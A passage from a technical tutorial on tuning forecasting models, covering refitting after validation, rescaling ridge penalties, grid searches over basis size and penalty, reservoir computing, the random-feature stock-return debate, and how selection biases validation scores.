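| Train on 2023–2024, validate on 2022 | 3% | 3% |

With the second layout, the forecast is too high for 2022 and too low for 2025, but the squared error is the same in both years. The validation score therefore correctly measures how much ignoring growth adds to this candidate's error.

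The symmetry no longer holds when a change alters which settings work best. Homes had the fewest heat pumps in 2022, so validating on that year may lead to choosing a winter curve that is too shallow for 2025, which would cause selection regret.

Lagged inputs also make training on older data less harmful. The fourteen recent values bring the current level of demand into each forecast, even if the coefficients are a year old. A model that predicts house prices without recent prices among its inputs has no such correction for price changes since its training period.

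### Refitting on all the data

Analysts often avoid this conflict by using the newest data first for validation and then for training. The analyst chooses K and lambda on 2024 data, then keeps them fixed and refits the coefficients on data from 2022 to 2024. *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (2026) does this for models of four commodity prices. For each test year, it runs a grid search on the two preceding years, then retrains the best configuration on the combined training and validation data.

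Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, tested the effect of refitting on recommender systems, which predict the item a user will choose next. They compared validating on the most recent data with validating on the complete histories of randomly chosen users, which leaves everyone else's recent data in the training set. The table shows test scores for one neural network on two data sets. Scores are higher when the chosen item appears nearer the top of ten recommendations.

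| Validation data | Diginetica, before and after refitting | Amazon Beauty, before and after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent data | 0.149, 0.160 | 0.022, 0.040 |
| Randomly chosen users | 0.159, 0.158 | 0.040, 0.040 |

Before refitting, validating on recent data produced the worse model, by a wide margin on Amazon Beauty, but refitting removed the difference. Validating on recent data also ranked the candidate settings slightly more reliably, and the ranking mostly stayed the same after refitting. When the validation data were each user's last item before the test period, refitting raised the score by 8% on Amazon Beauty but lowered it by 12% on Diginetica.

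Research on river-flow models supports the same conclusion. Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022), in *Time to Update the Split‐Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, found that calibrating on older data and validating on newer data gave worse test results in every analysis they ran. Calibrating on all the data and skipping validation was the most robust choice. This doesn't help an analyst choose K and lambda, but it supports refitting on all the data afterwards. *Rethinking the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, a thesis on the same experiments, recommends rebuilding the model on all available data after validation, before operational use.

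The drawback is that 2024 can no longer be used to check the refitted model. If a faulty meter corrupted some of that year's data, the refitted model would learn from the corrupted data, and only the test might reveal the problem. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025) describes the alternative of keeping the model from the last validation fold, which gives up some training data (in the running example, the most recent year).

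### Rescaling the penalty

Keeping lambda fixed can have different effects, depending on whether the program adds the penalty to the sum of the squared errors or to their mean. A Bayesian interpretation of ridge regression shows which quantity should stay fixed.

Suppose the errors are independent and normal with variance σ². Suppose also that, before seeing any data, the analyst expects each coefficient to come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The most probable coefficients given the data are then the ones that minimise

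sum of squared errors / (2σ²) + sum of squared coefficients / (2τ²)

Multiplying by 2σ² doesn't change which coefficients are best, and gives

sum of squared errors + (σ²/τ²) × sum of squared coefficients

So if the program uses the sum, the right lambda is σ²/τ², which doesn't depend on the amount of data. Dividing everything by the number of rows n gives the version with the mean:

mean squared error + (σ²/(nτ²)) × sum of squared coefficients

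Here lambda is σ²/(nτ²), so it must shrink as n grows. Refitting on 1,096 days instead of 730 multiplies it by 730/1,096, or 0.67 (0.65 if we count only usable rows, 689 and 1,055). A lambda of 0.30 chosen on 2024 therefore becomes 0.20 for the refit. Without this correction, the penalty would be about one and a half times as strong as it should be.

Liu and Dobriban (2019), in *Ridge Regression*, derive the same correction for k-fold cross-validation. Each fit uses only (k − 1)/k of the data, so they multiply the chosen lambda by that fraction (0.8 for five folds) before refitting. In their two tests on real data, the correction brought lambda closer to its best value but reduced the test error by only about 0.03% on a data set of songs and less than 2% on one of flights.

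Such small gains are expected. If each lambda in the grid is ten times the previous one, the candidate nearest the best value can already be off by a factor of about three. The derivation also assumes the same coefficients apply in all three years. If heating habits changed in 2024, the best penalty could move in either direction.

### When more data made forecasts useless

*How more data can hurt* (Zhang, Roque dos Santos and Cornelius, 2024) describes a case in which a fixed penalty on the sum failed badly. The paper studies next-generation reservoir computing, which predicts a system's next state from a linear combination of fixed functions of its current and previous states. Ridge regression sets the coefficients. To forecast further ahead, the model uses each prediction as input for the next.

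The task was to predict which of three magnets a swinging pendulum would settle at. The table shows results with lambda fixed at 0.01, along with two of the coefficients in the formula for the pendulum's acceleration.

| Simulated swings used for training | Wrong predictions | Coefficient on current velocity | Coefficient on previous velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 1.30 | −1.50 |
| 100 | 18% | 13.93 | −14.16 |
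| 1,000 | 100% | 109.56 | −109.98 |

With 1,000 swings, every forecast grew without bound, even though single-step predictions had kept improving. The two velocities are only a hundredth of a time unit apart, so they are almost equal and their huge coefficients nearly cancel. This works on the training data, but when the model runs on its own predictions, the two velocities differ slightly from any real pair, and the coefficients amplify that difference at each step.

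The sum of squared errors grows with the number of swings, so a fixed penalty has less influence as data is added. When the researchers multiplied the penalty weight, lambda, by the number of swings, adding data no longer caused the instability.

The penalty was needed here to keep repeated predictions stable, which is why the result seems to contradict the Bayesian rule that a penalty on the sum should stay the same. That rule is designed to give the best prediction from noisy data. The pendulum data had no noise, so σ² is zero and the rule would set the penalty to zero.

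The running example can't fail this way because each of its 28 horizons has its own coefficients and no forecast becomes an input. The risk applies to a model that forecasts one day ahead and repeats this 28 times, using each forecast as an input to the next. Refitting adds only 50% more data, far less than the tenfold increase between the last two rows of the table, but a model close to the limit could still cross it. The analyst can check by running the refitted model forward from a few dozen past origins and looking for absurd values.

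### Basis size and stopping time

The best K can also grow with the amount of data. An extra pair of waves adds two coefficients, and estimating them raises the expected squared error by about 2σ²/n if the errors are independent. Leaving out a real wave of height A raises it by A²/2, so the pair is worth including if A is greater than 2σ/√n. That threshold is 7.4% of the noise's standard deviation with 730 days and 6.0% with 1,096. Only waves between those two heights become worth adding after the refit, so keeping K fixed probably adds very little error.

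Neural networks raise a harder problem. They train in many passes over the data, called epochs, and early stopping ends training when the validation error stops improving. Once the validation data have been added to the training data, there is no separate validation error to show when to stop.

*Which Past Matters?* (2026), a study of stock forecasting, finds the number of epochs that works best on the validation data, then restarts from the same initial weights and trains on the refit data for that many epochs. But if the refit has 50% more data, each epoch contains 50% more updates at the same batch size. Keeping the number of updates fixed would instead mean training for a third fewer epochs. Neither rule exactly reproduces the original stopping point. In that study, the chosen number of epochs ranged from 1 to 12 with a median of 4, so one epoch more or less can be a large change.

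Cai and Ye's layout is most useful for networks that need a stopping time. The network trains on the newest data while older data determine when it stops, so it doesn't need to be refit. The layout is less useful for ridge regression, which has no stopping time to choose and is quick to refit.

### How often to refit and choose again

New data keep arriving after deployment, so forecasters must keep deciding whether to train on them or use them for validation. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on two retail sales data sets, including 28,298 daily series from the M5 competition with a 28-day horizon. Each model was trained on all the series in a data set together. Over a test year, Zanotti kept the M5 models' hyperparameters fixed and varied how often the models were retrained, from every week to never.

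For most models, retraining less often barely reduced the accuracy of point forecasts. Even without any retraining, their error was less than 5% higher than with the most frequent schedule. In the second data set, which has weekly sales, retraining less often even improved accuracy. On M5, it had a larger effect on forecasts of the range of likely sales, making them up to 5% or 6% worse. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%, although the reduction was smaller for neural networks on the daily data.

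Zanotti attributes the stable accuracy to stable demand patterns and warns that the result may not hold where patterns drift. Sales of one product in one shop are also very noisy, which can hide the effect of slightly outdated coefficients. Regional electricity demand is much smoother, so a 2% error in its level would be easier to notice. Since refitting a ridge model takes almost no compute, the retail results don't justify keeping its coefficients fixed for a year.

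Choosing the hyperparameters again is a separate decision from refitting the model. In *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting*, Vollmer, Glampson and colleagues (2020) forecast daily attendance at two London emergency departments over a two-year test period. In one experiment, they refitted their models and chose the hyperparameters again at intervals from one day to 730 days. For a penalised linear regression, doing this once for the whole period instead of daily raised the mean absolute error from 14.31 to 14.58 patients at St Mary's Hospital and from 10.60 to 10.64 at Charing Cross. The combined effect was small, but the experiment changed both intervals together, so it can't separate the effect of old coefficients from that of old hyperparameters.

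In another experiment they updated everything daily but varied the validation data used to choose the settings. For one tree-based model at Charing Cross, the error in predicting the next day's attendance was 12.50 patients with the settings that had done best the day before, and 10.68 with those that had done best on average over the whole validation period. Very recent data can therefore be a poor basis for choosing settings if there is too little of it. For the electricity model, a reasonable schedule would be to refit the coefficients every month but reconsider K and lambda only once a year, after the record gains another full winter.

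## What a grid search over penalty and basis size measures

K and lambda both limit how closely the model can follow the data, and many different pairs limit it about equally. The pair with the lowest validation error in a grid search therefore usually does not establish a fact about electricity demand, such as that the yearly pattern needs six waves.

### How ridge regression shrinks a fit

Put the values of the basis functions in a table X, with one row per training example and one column per function, and put the outcomes in a list y. Subtract the training mean from y and from every column, so that the constant b drops out and the penalty leaves it alone. If the program adds the penalty to the sum of the squared errors, the ridge coefficients are

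a = (XᵀX + lambda I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The columns of X usually overlap, since yesterday's demand and the demand of the day before rise and fall together. A singular value decomposition replaces them with patterns u_1, u_2 and so on, which run over the same rows but don't overlap. Each pattern has a singular value d_i. It is large if many columns share the pattern and small if the pattern shows up only in slight differences between columns. In these terms,

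fitted values = sum over i of [ d_i² / (d_i² + lambda) ] × (u_iᵀy) u_i

The part (u_iᵀy) u_i is as much of the outcomes as pattern i can account for. Ordinary least squares keeps all of it, and ridge regression keeps the fraction in square brackets. The sum of these fractions is the effective number of coefficients. Suppose X has four columns, with squared singular values of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1:

| Squared singular value | Fraction kept, lambda = 1 | Fraction kept, lambda = 10 |
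|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Sum | 2.49 | 1.51 |

At lambda = 1, the model's four coefficients give it about as much freedom as two and a half unpenalised coefficients would. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines this effective number of coefficients by how strongly the fitted values respond to the observed outcomes, and adds one for the constant. The effective number also replaces the plain count of coefficients in the earlier formula for the gap between training error and error on fresh outcomes.

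### Why many pairs score alike

Lowering K removes patterns, while raising lambda shrinks the weak ones. If lambda has already shrunk a pattern to almost nothing, removing it changes little. For the four patterns above, the table gives the expected squared distance between the fitted and true values, summed over the training rows. It assumes a noise variance of 1 and a true coefficient of 1 on each pattern.

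| Patterns in the model | lambda = 0.5 | lambda = 1 | lambda = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2.58 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Weakest one removed | 2.58 | 2.50 | 2.63 |

With 700 rows, the best and worst of these six settings differ in mean squared error by 0.14/700, or 0.02% of the noise variance, which is too small for any validation year to detect. On a plot of error over the whole grid, such settings form a long, nearly flat valley, and which point in it has the lowest error is a matter of chance.

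The sine and cosine waves of the running example are an exception. Over two years of daily data they are nearly orthogonal, so they all have about the same squared singular value, roughly 345 for 689 training rows. With K = 50 and lambda = 345, the 100 wave coefficients have about 50 effective degrees of freedom, the same as with K = 25 and no penalty. But the penalty halves the height of the main yearly wave, which the smaller model keeps at full height, so the two models would give quite different forecasts in January.

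The analyst can make lambda act more like K by multiplying the penalty on wave j by j⁴, which in effect penalizes the curvature of the yearly pattern. With lambda = 0.55, the model keeps 99.8% of the yearly wave, half of wave 5 and 6% of wave 10. The waves have a total of 9.8 effective coefficients if K = 10 and 10.1 if K = 50, so K has little effect once it is large enough.

The sweep in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Häußer, 2026) shows a valley in forecast error and the limits of that pattern. It covered 1,320 settings on 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series from the M4 competition. An echo state network feeds the series into a reservoir of randomly connected units and forecasts by ridge regression on their states, so the number of units corresponds to K. The score was the forecast's mean absolute error divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the training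 data.

The thirty best monthly settings scored between 0.878 and 0.890. They all have units that update quickly and fairly strong connections between units, but they differ in reservoir size. A reservoir 50% larger than the winner's, with the other settings unchanged, scored 0.884, still within this range, probably because the procedure chose a new lambda for each reservoir. An analyst could reasonably report the fast updates and fairly strong connections as results and treat reservoir size as a matter of convenience.

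Several pairs of penalty and basis size K may have nearly the same validation error. Among the pairs whose ranking changes from one validation year to another, a sensible choice is the one with the smallest K or the strongest penalty.

### Inputs on different scales

The fraction d²/(d² + lambda) depends on the units of the inputs. If demand typically varies by 50 gigawatt-hours around its mean, the squares of one lag column sum to about 1.7 million over the training rows, compared with 345 for a wave. A lambda of 345 therefore halves the contribution of every wave but barely shrinks that of the general level of recent demand. Recording demand in megawatt-hours would make the lag column's sum another million times larger. Dividing each column by its training-period standard deviation keeps the forecast from changing with the units.

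Random features, which are fixed functions with randomly drawn weights, cause a less visible version of the problem because they largely repeat each other when there are many of them. In the extreme case, all K features are copies of one function whose squared values sum to 10, and together they form a single pattern with a squared singular value of 10K. At lambda = 100, the model keeps 9% of that pattern with one copy, 50% with ten and 91% with a hundred. So the penalty goes from heavy to light along the grid's lambda = 100 row as features are added.

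*Free-Probability Kernels for Zero-Rollout Hyperparameter Selection in Reservoir Computing* (Malacarne, Ceni and Gallicchio, 2026) avoids this by dividing every feature by the square root of the number of units. *Towards A Unified Analysis of Random Fourier Features* (2018) instead multiplies the penalty by the number of features, which has the same effect. Neither correction suits the sine and cosine waves, because adding wave 10 doesn't change the singular value of wave 1.

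Prediction can fail for the same reason when the input is weak. *Constraints on parameter choices for successful reservoir computing* (Storm, Gustavsson and Mehlig, 2022) reports that the ridge penalty set a minimum for how strongly the input had to drive the reservoir for prediction to work.

### The range and spacing of the grid

If the best setting is on the edge of the grid, a better one may lie beyond it. Häußer's best quarterly setting used the largest reservoir in the sweep, with 0.6 units per observation. The next size down scored 1.081, against 1.078 for the largest, so an even larger reservoir probably wouldn't have improved the score much. When Häußer compared sizes by their median score across all the other settings, the middle size had the best median.

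The singular values determine the range of lambda worth searching. A lambda 100 times the largest squared singular value keeps less than 1% of every pattern, and a lambda of one hundredth of the smallest squared singular value keeps more than 99%. In the four-pattern example, the range is 0.001 to 10,000. If the selected lambda is still at the upper end, the model is forecasting roughly the training average, and the inputs have not detectably improved its forecasts in the validation period.

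Choosing the largest penalty is good evidence that the features have little forecasting power only if there is a decent amount of validation data. Guo and colleagues forecast monthly US stock returns from 12,000 random features, with the penalty lambda allowed to go up to a billion, and validation chose the maximum in 47.68% of months. They take this as a sign that the features have negligible forecasting power. But each choice rested on a single validation month. Monthly returns vary far more than the forecasts do, so the actual return usually lies above or below all the candidates' forecasts, and validation then selects the highest or lowest forecast. That forecast will often come from one end of the penalty grid, so the largest penalty could be chosen nearly half the time even if the features had modest forecasting power.

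The spacing of lambda values matters because the fraction kept depends on the ratio of lambda to d². Raising lambda from 1 to 10 lowered the effective number of coefficients from 2.49 to 1.51, but raising it by another 9, to 19, lowers the number only to 1.24. Evenly spaced values therefore fall mostly where the effective number changes little. Häußer drew lambda uniformly between 0.0001 and 2, taking twice as many values as the reservoir had units. Only 0.5% of such draws fall below 0.01, so with 50 units and 100 draws there is a 61% chance of testing no value that small. Draws spread evenly on a logarithmic scale would put 47% of the values there. Malacarne and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, with fifteen values from 10⁻¹² to 100, each ten times the last.

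### Reusing lambda at another basis size

To save time, an analyst may tune lambda at K = 3 and then compare basis sizes at that value. A model with only six wave coefficients can't overfit much, so the best lambda is probably small, and a model with K = 50 would then be almost unpenalised and do worse. The comparison would show only that K = 50 does badly with a penalty tuned for K = 3. The usual sign of this problem is that the best K changes when the analyst repeats the comparison at another lambda.

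Searching all pairs avoids this, and for ridge regression it takes little extra computation. The singular value decomposition doesn't depend on lambda, so one decomposition per K gives the fits for every lambda on the list. Another option is to build the grid from effective numbers of coefficients, say 5, 10, 20 and 40, and solve for the lambda that gives each one at each K.

Malacarne and colleagues also choose lambda again after changing the reservoir size. Some of their searches used reservoirs of 500 units, while the final models had up to 20,000. They kept the other settings, such as connection strength, when they changed the size.

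Some grids have the opposite fault and test the same model many times. Storm and colleagues derive a formula for the stability of a large reservoir in which three common settings appear only as a product: the number of units, the share of possible connections in use, and the variance of the connection weights. If each setting takes five values, each double the last, the 125 combinations give only 13 different products. The number of units still matters separately, because more units can give the regression more patterns to use.

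### Random features and their seeds

A reservoir's random weights depend on the random number generator's starting number, or seed, a setting that most grids omit. Häußer refitted the best monthly setting with 30 seeds, and the scores ranged from 0.878 to 0.907. This range is wider than the range across the thirty best settings, so the order of those settings under a single seed is largely luck.

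The worst seed ranks last because of a single series. Its error on that series was 60.4 times that of the naive benchmark, which added 0.025 to its average over 2,400 series. Without that series, the seed would have scored about 0.882 and ranked near the top. One such outlier barely changes the median score, so the median is worth reporting alongside the mean.

The seed used in the original search ranked first of the 30 on monthly data and tied for first on quarterly data. The search had picked the setting that worked best with that seed, so part of the seed's score was luck. Häußer warns against concluding that the seed is special.

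The remedy is to run every setting with the same few seeds and compare averages. Malacarne and colleagues used three seeds per candidate, while *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) recommends averaging over several hundred draws when forecasting stock returns. The analyst also has to choose between averaging the errors and averaging the forecasts. Suppose two seeds forecast 98 and 104, and the outcome is 100. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10, but the average forecast of 101 has a squared error of 1. The score should be the average error if a single reservoir will run in practice, and the error of the average forecast if the mean of many will be used.

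### When coefficients are about as many as observations

Without a penalty, the error on new data of a model with random features can rise steeply as the number of features approaches the number of training rows, then fall as more features are added. Statisticians call this double descent. When the two numbers are about equal, the model has just enough features to fit every training outcome exactly, and that fit needs very large coefficients because some singular values of the feature matrix are close to zero. With many more features, many exact fits exist, and the standard solution is the one with the smallest coefficients.

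If the features are independent, equally scaled and useless for prediction, the extra squared error beyond the peak has a simple form:

extra error = noise variance / (γ − 1), where γ = features / training rows, for γ above 1

This is ten times the noise variance at γ = 1.1, equal to it at γ = 2 and a thousandth of it at γ = 1,001. Guo and colleagues plot the same peak at γ = 1 for stock returns, and a very strong penalty removes it.

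In *Effective Training Principles of Physical Reservoirs*, Saeed, Müftüoglu and colleagues (2026) found severe overfitting with a reservoir that used light in an optical fibre. They encoded images of handwritten digits in laser pulses, measured the spectrum of the light that came out, and trained a linear regression on that spectrum to recognise the digit.

| Wavelengths used | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
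|---|---|---|
| All 2,201 | 100% | 36.88% |
| 200 chosen by how much they vary | 92.24% | 91.88% |

The study used 2,400 images and a 4:1 split, which left 1,920 for training. The full model used 2,201 wavelengths, so γ was 1.15, close to the peak. The collapse therefore probably reflects how close the basis size was to the number of training images, as well as how large it was. A basis of 20,000 wavelengths might have done better.

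On the study's harder task, separating points on four interleaved spirals, adding a ridge penalty raised the best basis size from 200 wavelengths to 350 and the peak accuracy from about 90% to 93.5%. Both accuracies are slightly too high because the settings seem to have been chosen by their test accuracy. Classifying images is also a different task from forecasting, although the algebra of the regression is the same.

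A model of fixed size can also reach the peak as its training record grows. A reservoir of 1,000 units, refitted every day on a growing record, passes γ = 1 when the record reaches 1,000 rows. A small positive lambda is a simple safeguard. Ballarin, Dellaportas and colleagues mention the risk in *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (2022). In their forecasts of US economic growth, validation always selected a penalty above zero.

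### Scoring one step when the forecast takes many

If lambda is tuned on one-step errors, a model that uses its own forecasts as inputs can get worse at long forecasts while its one-step error keeps improving, as the pendulum model did.

Ballarin and colleagues chose lambda by the one-step error on the last 50 observations, although they also forecast up to four quarters ahead. Häußer chose lambda by the one-step fit to the training data, but ranked the reservoir settings by their errors over the full 18 months or eight quarters.

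Barbosa and Gauthier (2022), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Chaos Using Next-Generation Reservoir Computing*, fitted the coefficients to one-step errors but searched for the penalty that kept the repeated forecasts accurate for longest. For each penalty, they measured the time until the normalised error reached 0.3 and averaged it over 100 forecasts, using ten training sets with ten starting points each. The averaging was necessary because a few forecasts could easily have put the penalties in the wrong order. In one simulated weather model, the forecasts lasted 0.66 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. With long training records, the penalty made little difference in two of their three systems.

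In the running example, where no forecast becomes an input, the analyst could choose a different lambda for each of the 28 horizons.

### Choosing without a validation period

Criteria that correct the training error for overfitting would free 2024 for fitting. Let S be the sum of squared training errors, n the number of rows and p the effective number of coefficients, including the constant. Generalised cross-validation picks the setting with the lowest value of

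GCV = (S/n) / (1 − p/n)²

Generalized cross-validation (GCV) approximates leaving out one row at a time, without refitting the model for each row. In ridge regression, the error for a left-out row equals its ordinary training error divided by 1 − h, where h measures how strongly the row's observed value affects its own fitted value. GCV replaces each row's h with the average, p/n, where p is the effective number of parameters and n is the number of rows.

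The corrected Akaike criterion, which OTexts used earlier to choose the number of waves, is

AICc = n ln(S/n) + 2q + 2q(q + 1)/(n − q − 1), with q = p + 1

where the extra 1 stands for the noise variance. The plain AIC leaves out the last term. The BIC also leaves it out and charges ln(n) per coefficient instead of 2.

The criteria differ in how strict they are. In the running example without a penalty, raising K from 3 to 50 increases the number of coefficients from 21 to 115, on 689 rows. Even if the extra waves were useless and the errors independent, adding the waves would lower the training error by about 14%. The drop needed to accept them is 24% under AIC, 26% under GCV, 29% under AICc and 59% under BIC. With ridge regression, the choice of criterion can matter much less. At Häußer's best monthly setting, using AICc or the related Hannan–Quinn criterion gave a score of 0.878, and using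 AIC or BIC gave 0.881.

All these formulas, like k-fold, require uncorrelated errors, but at a horizon of 28 days neighbouring errors share most of their surprises. If each error is the sum of 28 equally important daily surprises, about nine tenths of its variance lies in cycles longer than 28 days, as do the first 13 waves. In two years of data, those waves could absorb roughly two fifths of the error variance by chance, and GCV would accept them even if they reduced it by only about 8%. GCV would therefore choose far too large a K, while a separate validation year would show that it was too large.

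The formulas' other weakness is that they can't account for drift, because they estimate the error on new data from the same process as the training data. When demand grows by 2% a year, ignoring growth adds only about 1.3 squared percentage points to the flat forecast's training error, but adds 9 to its validation error on 2024 and 25 to its test error on 2025.

Malacarne and colleagues chose the penalty lambda by generalized cross-validation (GCV) for their real data, electricity-transformer temperatures and mobile-phone traffic. These series drift, and they didn't want lambda to depend on one validation window as well. They still used a later validation block to choose the reservoir's other settings. For the hourly temperatures, they kept only every 43rd forecast origin so that targets up to 12 hours ahead never overlapped, which makes GCV's assumption more plausible. This left about 200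 training examples for a reservoir of 20,000 units.

The study's main result is a search method that needs less computation. It replaced 156,600 trial runs on ten artificial tasks with a formula that predicts how each reservoir would behave, and the average score fell only from 0.774 to 0.772, where 1 is perfect. On the real data, every search method used the same rule for lambda, so the comparison doesn't show whether GCV was a better rule than validation would have been.

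For the running example, GCV is a reasonable choice for forecasts one day ahead, where the errors of a good model are nearly uncorrelated. At longer horizons, validating on whole years is safer. Keeping only every 28th row would remove the overlap but leave about 25 rows.

### The dispute over stock returns

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models do better when the basis is large enough to give them more coefficients than observations. One model turns 15 monthly predictors into 12,000 random features and fits them to the last 12 months of US stock returns. Its forecast determines how much to invest. The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation, rose with the number of features. The paper reports that this generally holds even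 with minimal regularisation, and that the gains come largely from predicting recessions.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy performed well and disputes that it learned anything from the 12 months. With more features than observations, an unpenalised forecast is a weighted average of the training returns, and the weights depend on how much each past month resembles the present one. For 12,000 random features, the resemblance between two months is close to

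exp(−2 × squared distance between their predictors)

The similarity between two months is 0.98 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. Most predictors change slowly, so the latest months resemble the present most and get the largest weights. The model therefore invests more after recent gains, a strategy traders call momentum. It also invests less when the predictors are volatile, because their values then differ more from month to month.

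Nagel tested this by altering the returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. A model that learned from its data should have reversed its bets, but the random-feature model kept the same positive weights on recent returns and lost money relative to the market. In another test, Nagel removed most of the predictive content from the 15 predictors but preserved how slowly and unevenly they move, and the strategy earned nearly the same abnormal returns as before.

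Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the theory or the empirical findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of features, from effective complexity, which also depends on shrinkage. They also defend averaging over many random draws. Another critic, Buncic, averaged the forecasts across draws before scoring them and, according to Nagel, found no benefit from extra features. Kelly and Malamud answer that averaging many small models effectively produces a complex one.

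Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 after adding a constant to the model. The table shows Sharpe ratios for the 12-month training window.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Follow the average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 12,000 features, lambda = 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 features, lambda chosen by validation | 0.53 | 0.34 |

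The models with 12,000 features do about as well as a plain average of 12 numbers, and since 1975 all of them have done worse than holding the market. With lambda chosen by validation, the median effective number of coefficients was 2.49, including the constant. When Guo and colleagues gave the model predictors from randomly chosen other periods, about two thirds of the runs had a higher Sharpe ratio than the model had with the real predictors.

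The critics have the better evidence on whether the model learns from 12 months of data, because the tests with altered returns and shuffled predictors address that question directly. Guo and colleagues go further and conclude that the standard predictors have no forecasting power. Their results, including those with five- and ten-year windows, are consistent with this, but a weak signal could go undetected in samples that short. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) addresses this possibility by deriving a lower bound on true predictability, using up to 20,000 random features.

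As K grows, a model can improve by moving closer to a simple rule, in this case an average of recent returns. Neither side's results support treating a falling error curve as proof that the extra functions capture a predictive pattern. An analyst who sees validation error fall as K grows should also score the simple rule on the same days. In the running example, the rules to score are the training-period average and the seasonal naive forecast.

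## How searching many settings overfits the validation period

A grid search keeps the pair of K and lambda with the lowest validation error. That error is probably too low as an estimate of the pair's error on new data, because the search favours settings that happened to suit the validation period. Another pair in the grid may also forecast new data more accurately.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines meta-overfitting as the chosen setting's test error minus its validation error. It defines overtuning as the chosen setting's test error minus the lowest test error among the settings that, at some point in the search, had the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is narrower than selection regret, which compares the chosen setting with every candidate.

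A search can choose the right setting even when that setting's validation error is misleadingly low. In one of their examples, the first setting has a validation error of 0.30 and a test error of 0.40, and the second has 0.20 and 0.35. The search chooses the second setting, which is the right choice because its test error is also lower, although its validation error is far too optimistic. If its test error had been 0.45, the search would have chosen the worse setting.

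An untouched test period reveals an overly optimistic validation error, but it doesn't correct a poor choice of setting. Suppose the winning setting has an error of 12 in the 2024 validation period and 16 in the 2025 test period. The analyst now knows that 12 was too optimistic, but the model hasn't improved. Choosing another setting by its 2025 error would turn 2025 into a second validation period.

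Part of the rise from 12 to 16 may have come from 2025 being harder to forecast, rather than from the search. The seasonal naive forecast gives a rough check because it has no settings to choose. If its error rose by 25%, from 24 to 30, the change of year probably explains about 3 of the 4 points.

### How far the best score falls below the truth

Suppose M settings all have the same true error, and the measured error of each is the true error plus s × z. Here s is the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation in a validation score. Each z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The search picks the setting with the lowest z. Because the distribution is symmetric around zero, the lowest of M draws is on average as far below zero as the highest is above it.

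The probability that all M draws are below x is Φ(x)^M, where Φ(x) is the probability that one draw is. Differentiating gives the density of the highest draw, and averaging x over that density gives

expected shortfall = s × ∫ x M φ(x) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

where φ is the normal density. The integral has to be computed numerically:

| Number of settings, M | Shortfall of the best score, in standard errors |
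|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The bias grows quickly at first and then slowly as more settings are tried. It also skews comparisons when one method has more settings than another. The best of 100 ridge models has an unfair advantage on the validation data over a single seasonal naive forecast.

The bias is smaller for real candidates, whose errors rise and fall together with the weather. If the measured errors of every pair of settings have correlation c, each is the sum of a part common to all settings and a separate part with standard deviation s√(1 − c). The common part averages to zero and doesn't affect which setting has the lowest error, so the shortfall in the table is multiplied by √(1 − c). With c = 0.96, the factor is 0.2, and the measured error of the best of 100 settings is only 0.5 standard errors too low.

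The correlation is highest between neighbours on a grid, since settings such as K = 9 and K = 10 give nearly the same forecasts. If 100 settings consist of ten groups of ten near-copies, the bias is close to 1.54, the value for ten settings. Making a grid finer therefore adds much less bias than extending it to new kinds of model.

The second problem can't arise when all settings are equally good. Now suppose the settings' true errors also vary, following a normal distribution with standard deviation t. The next table shows average results for 100 settings with independent measurement errors. All figures are in standard errors.

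| Spread of true errors, t | Winner's score is too low by | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Regret is largest when the real differences between settings are a little smaller than the noise. If the differences are much smaller than the noise, a wrong choice barely increases forecast error, and serious mistakes are rare once the differences are much larger. This fits the earlier ranking study of 3,111 series, in which the candidate chosen on validation data was seldom the best but usually almost as good.

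### Why 90 daily errors are worth about 22

For a time series, the usual standard error is too small to use in the formula. It is calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the daily losses by √n, which assumes that the losses are independent. But a cold week can produce seven large losses in a row, and those seven days provide less information about the model than seven scattered days would.

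Let r_l be the correlation between losses l days apart. The variance of the average loss is then

(variance of one loss / n) × [1 + 2 × sum over l = 1 to n − 1 of (1 − l/n) r_l]

Dividing n by the square bracket gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent losses that would give an equally precise average. If the correlation is ρ at one day, ρ² at two days and so on, the effective sample size is approximately

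n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With 90 daily losses and ρ = 0.6, the effective sample size is 90 × 0.4/1.6 = 22.5, so the standard error is twice what the usual formula gives.

Suppose the true mean squared error is 16 and the forecast errors are normal, so the daily squared errors have a standard deviation of about 22.6. Over 90 days, the usual standard error of the mean, which assumes the days are independent, is 2.4, but the correct one is 4.8 because the squared errors are correlated from day to day. If 100 settings all have this true error, and their squared errors have a correlation of 0.96 between settings, the best validation score will be about 13.6 instead of 16.

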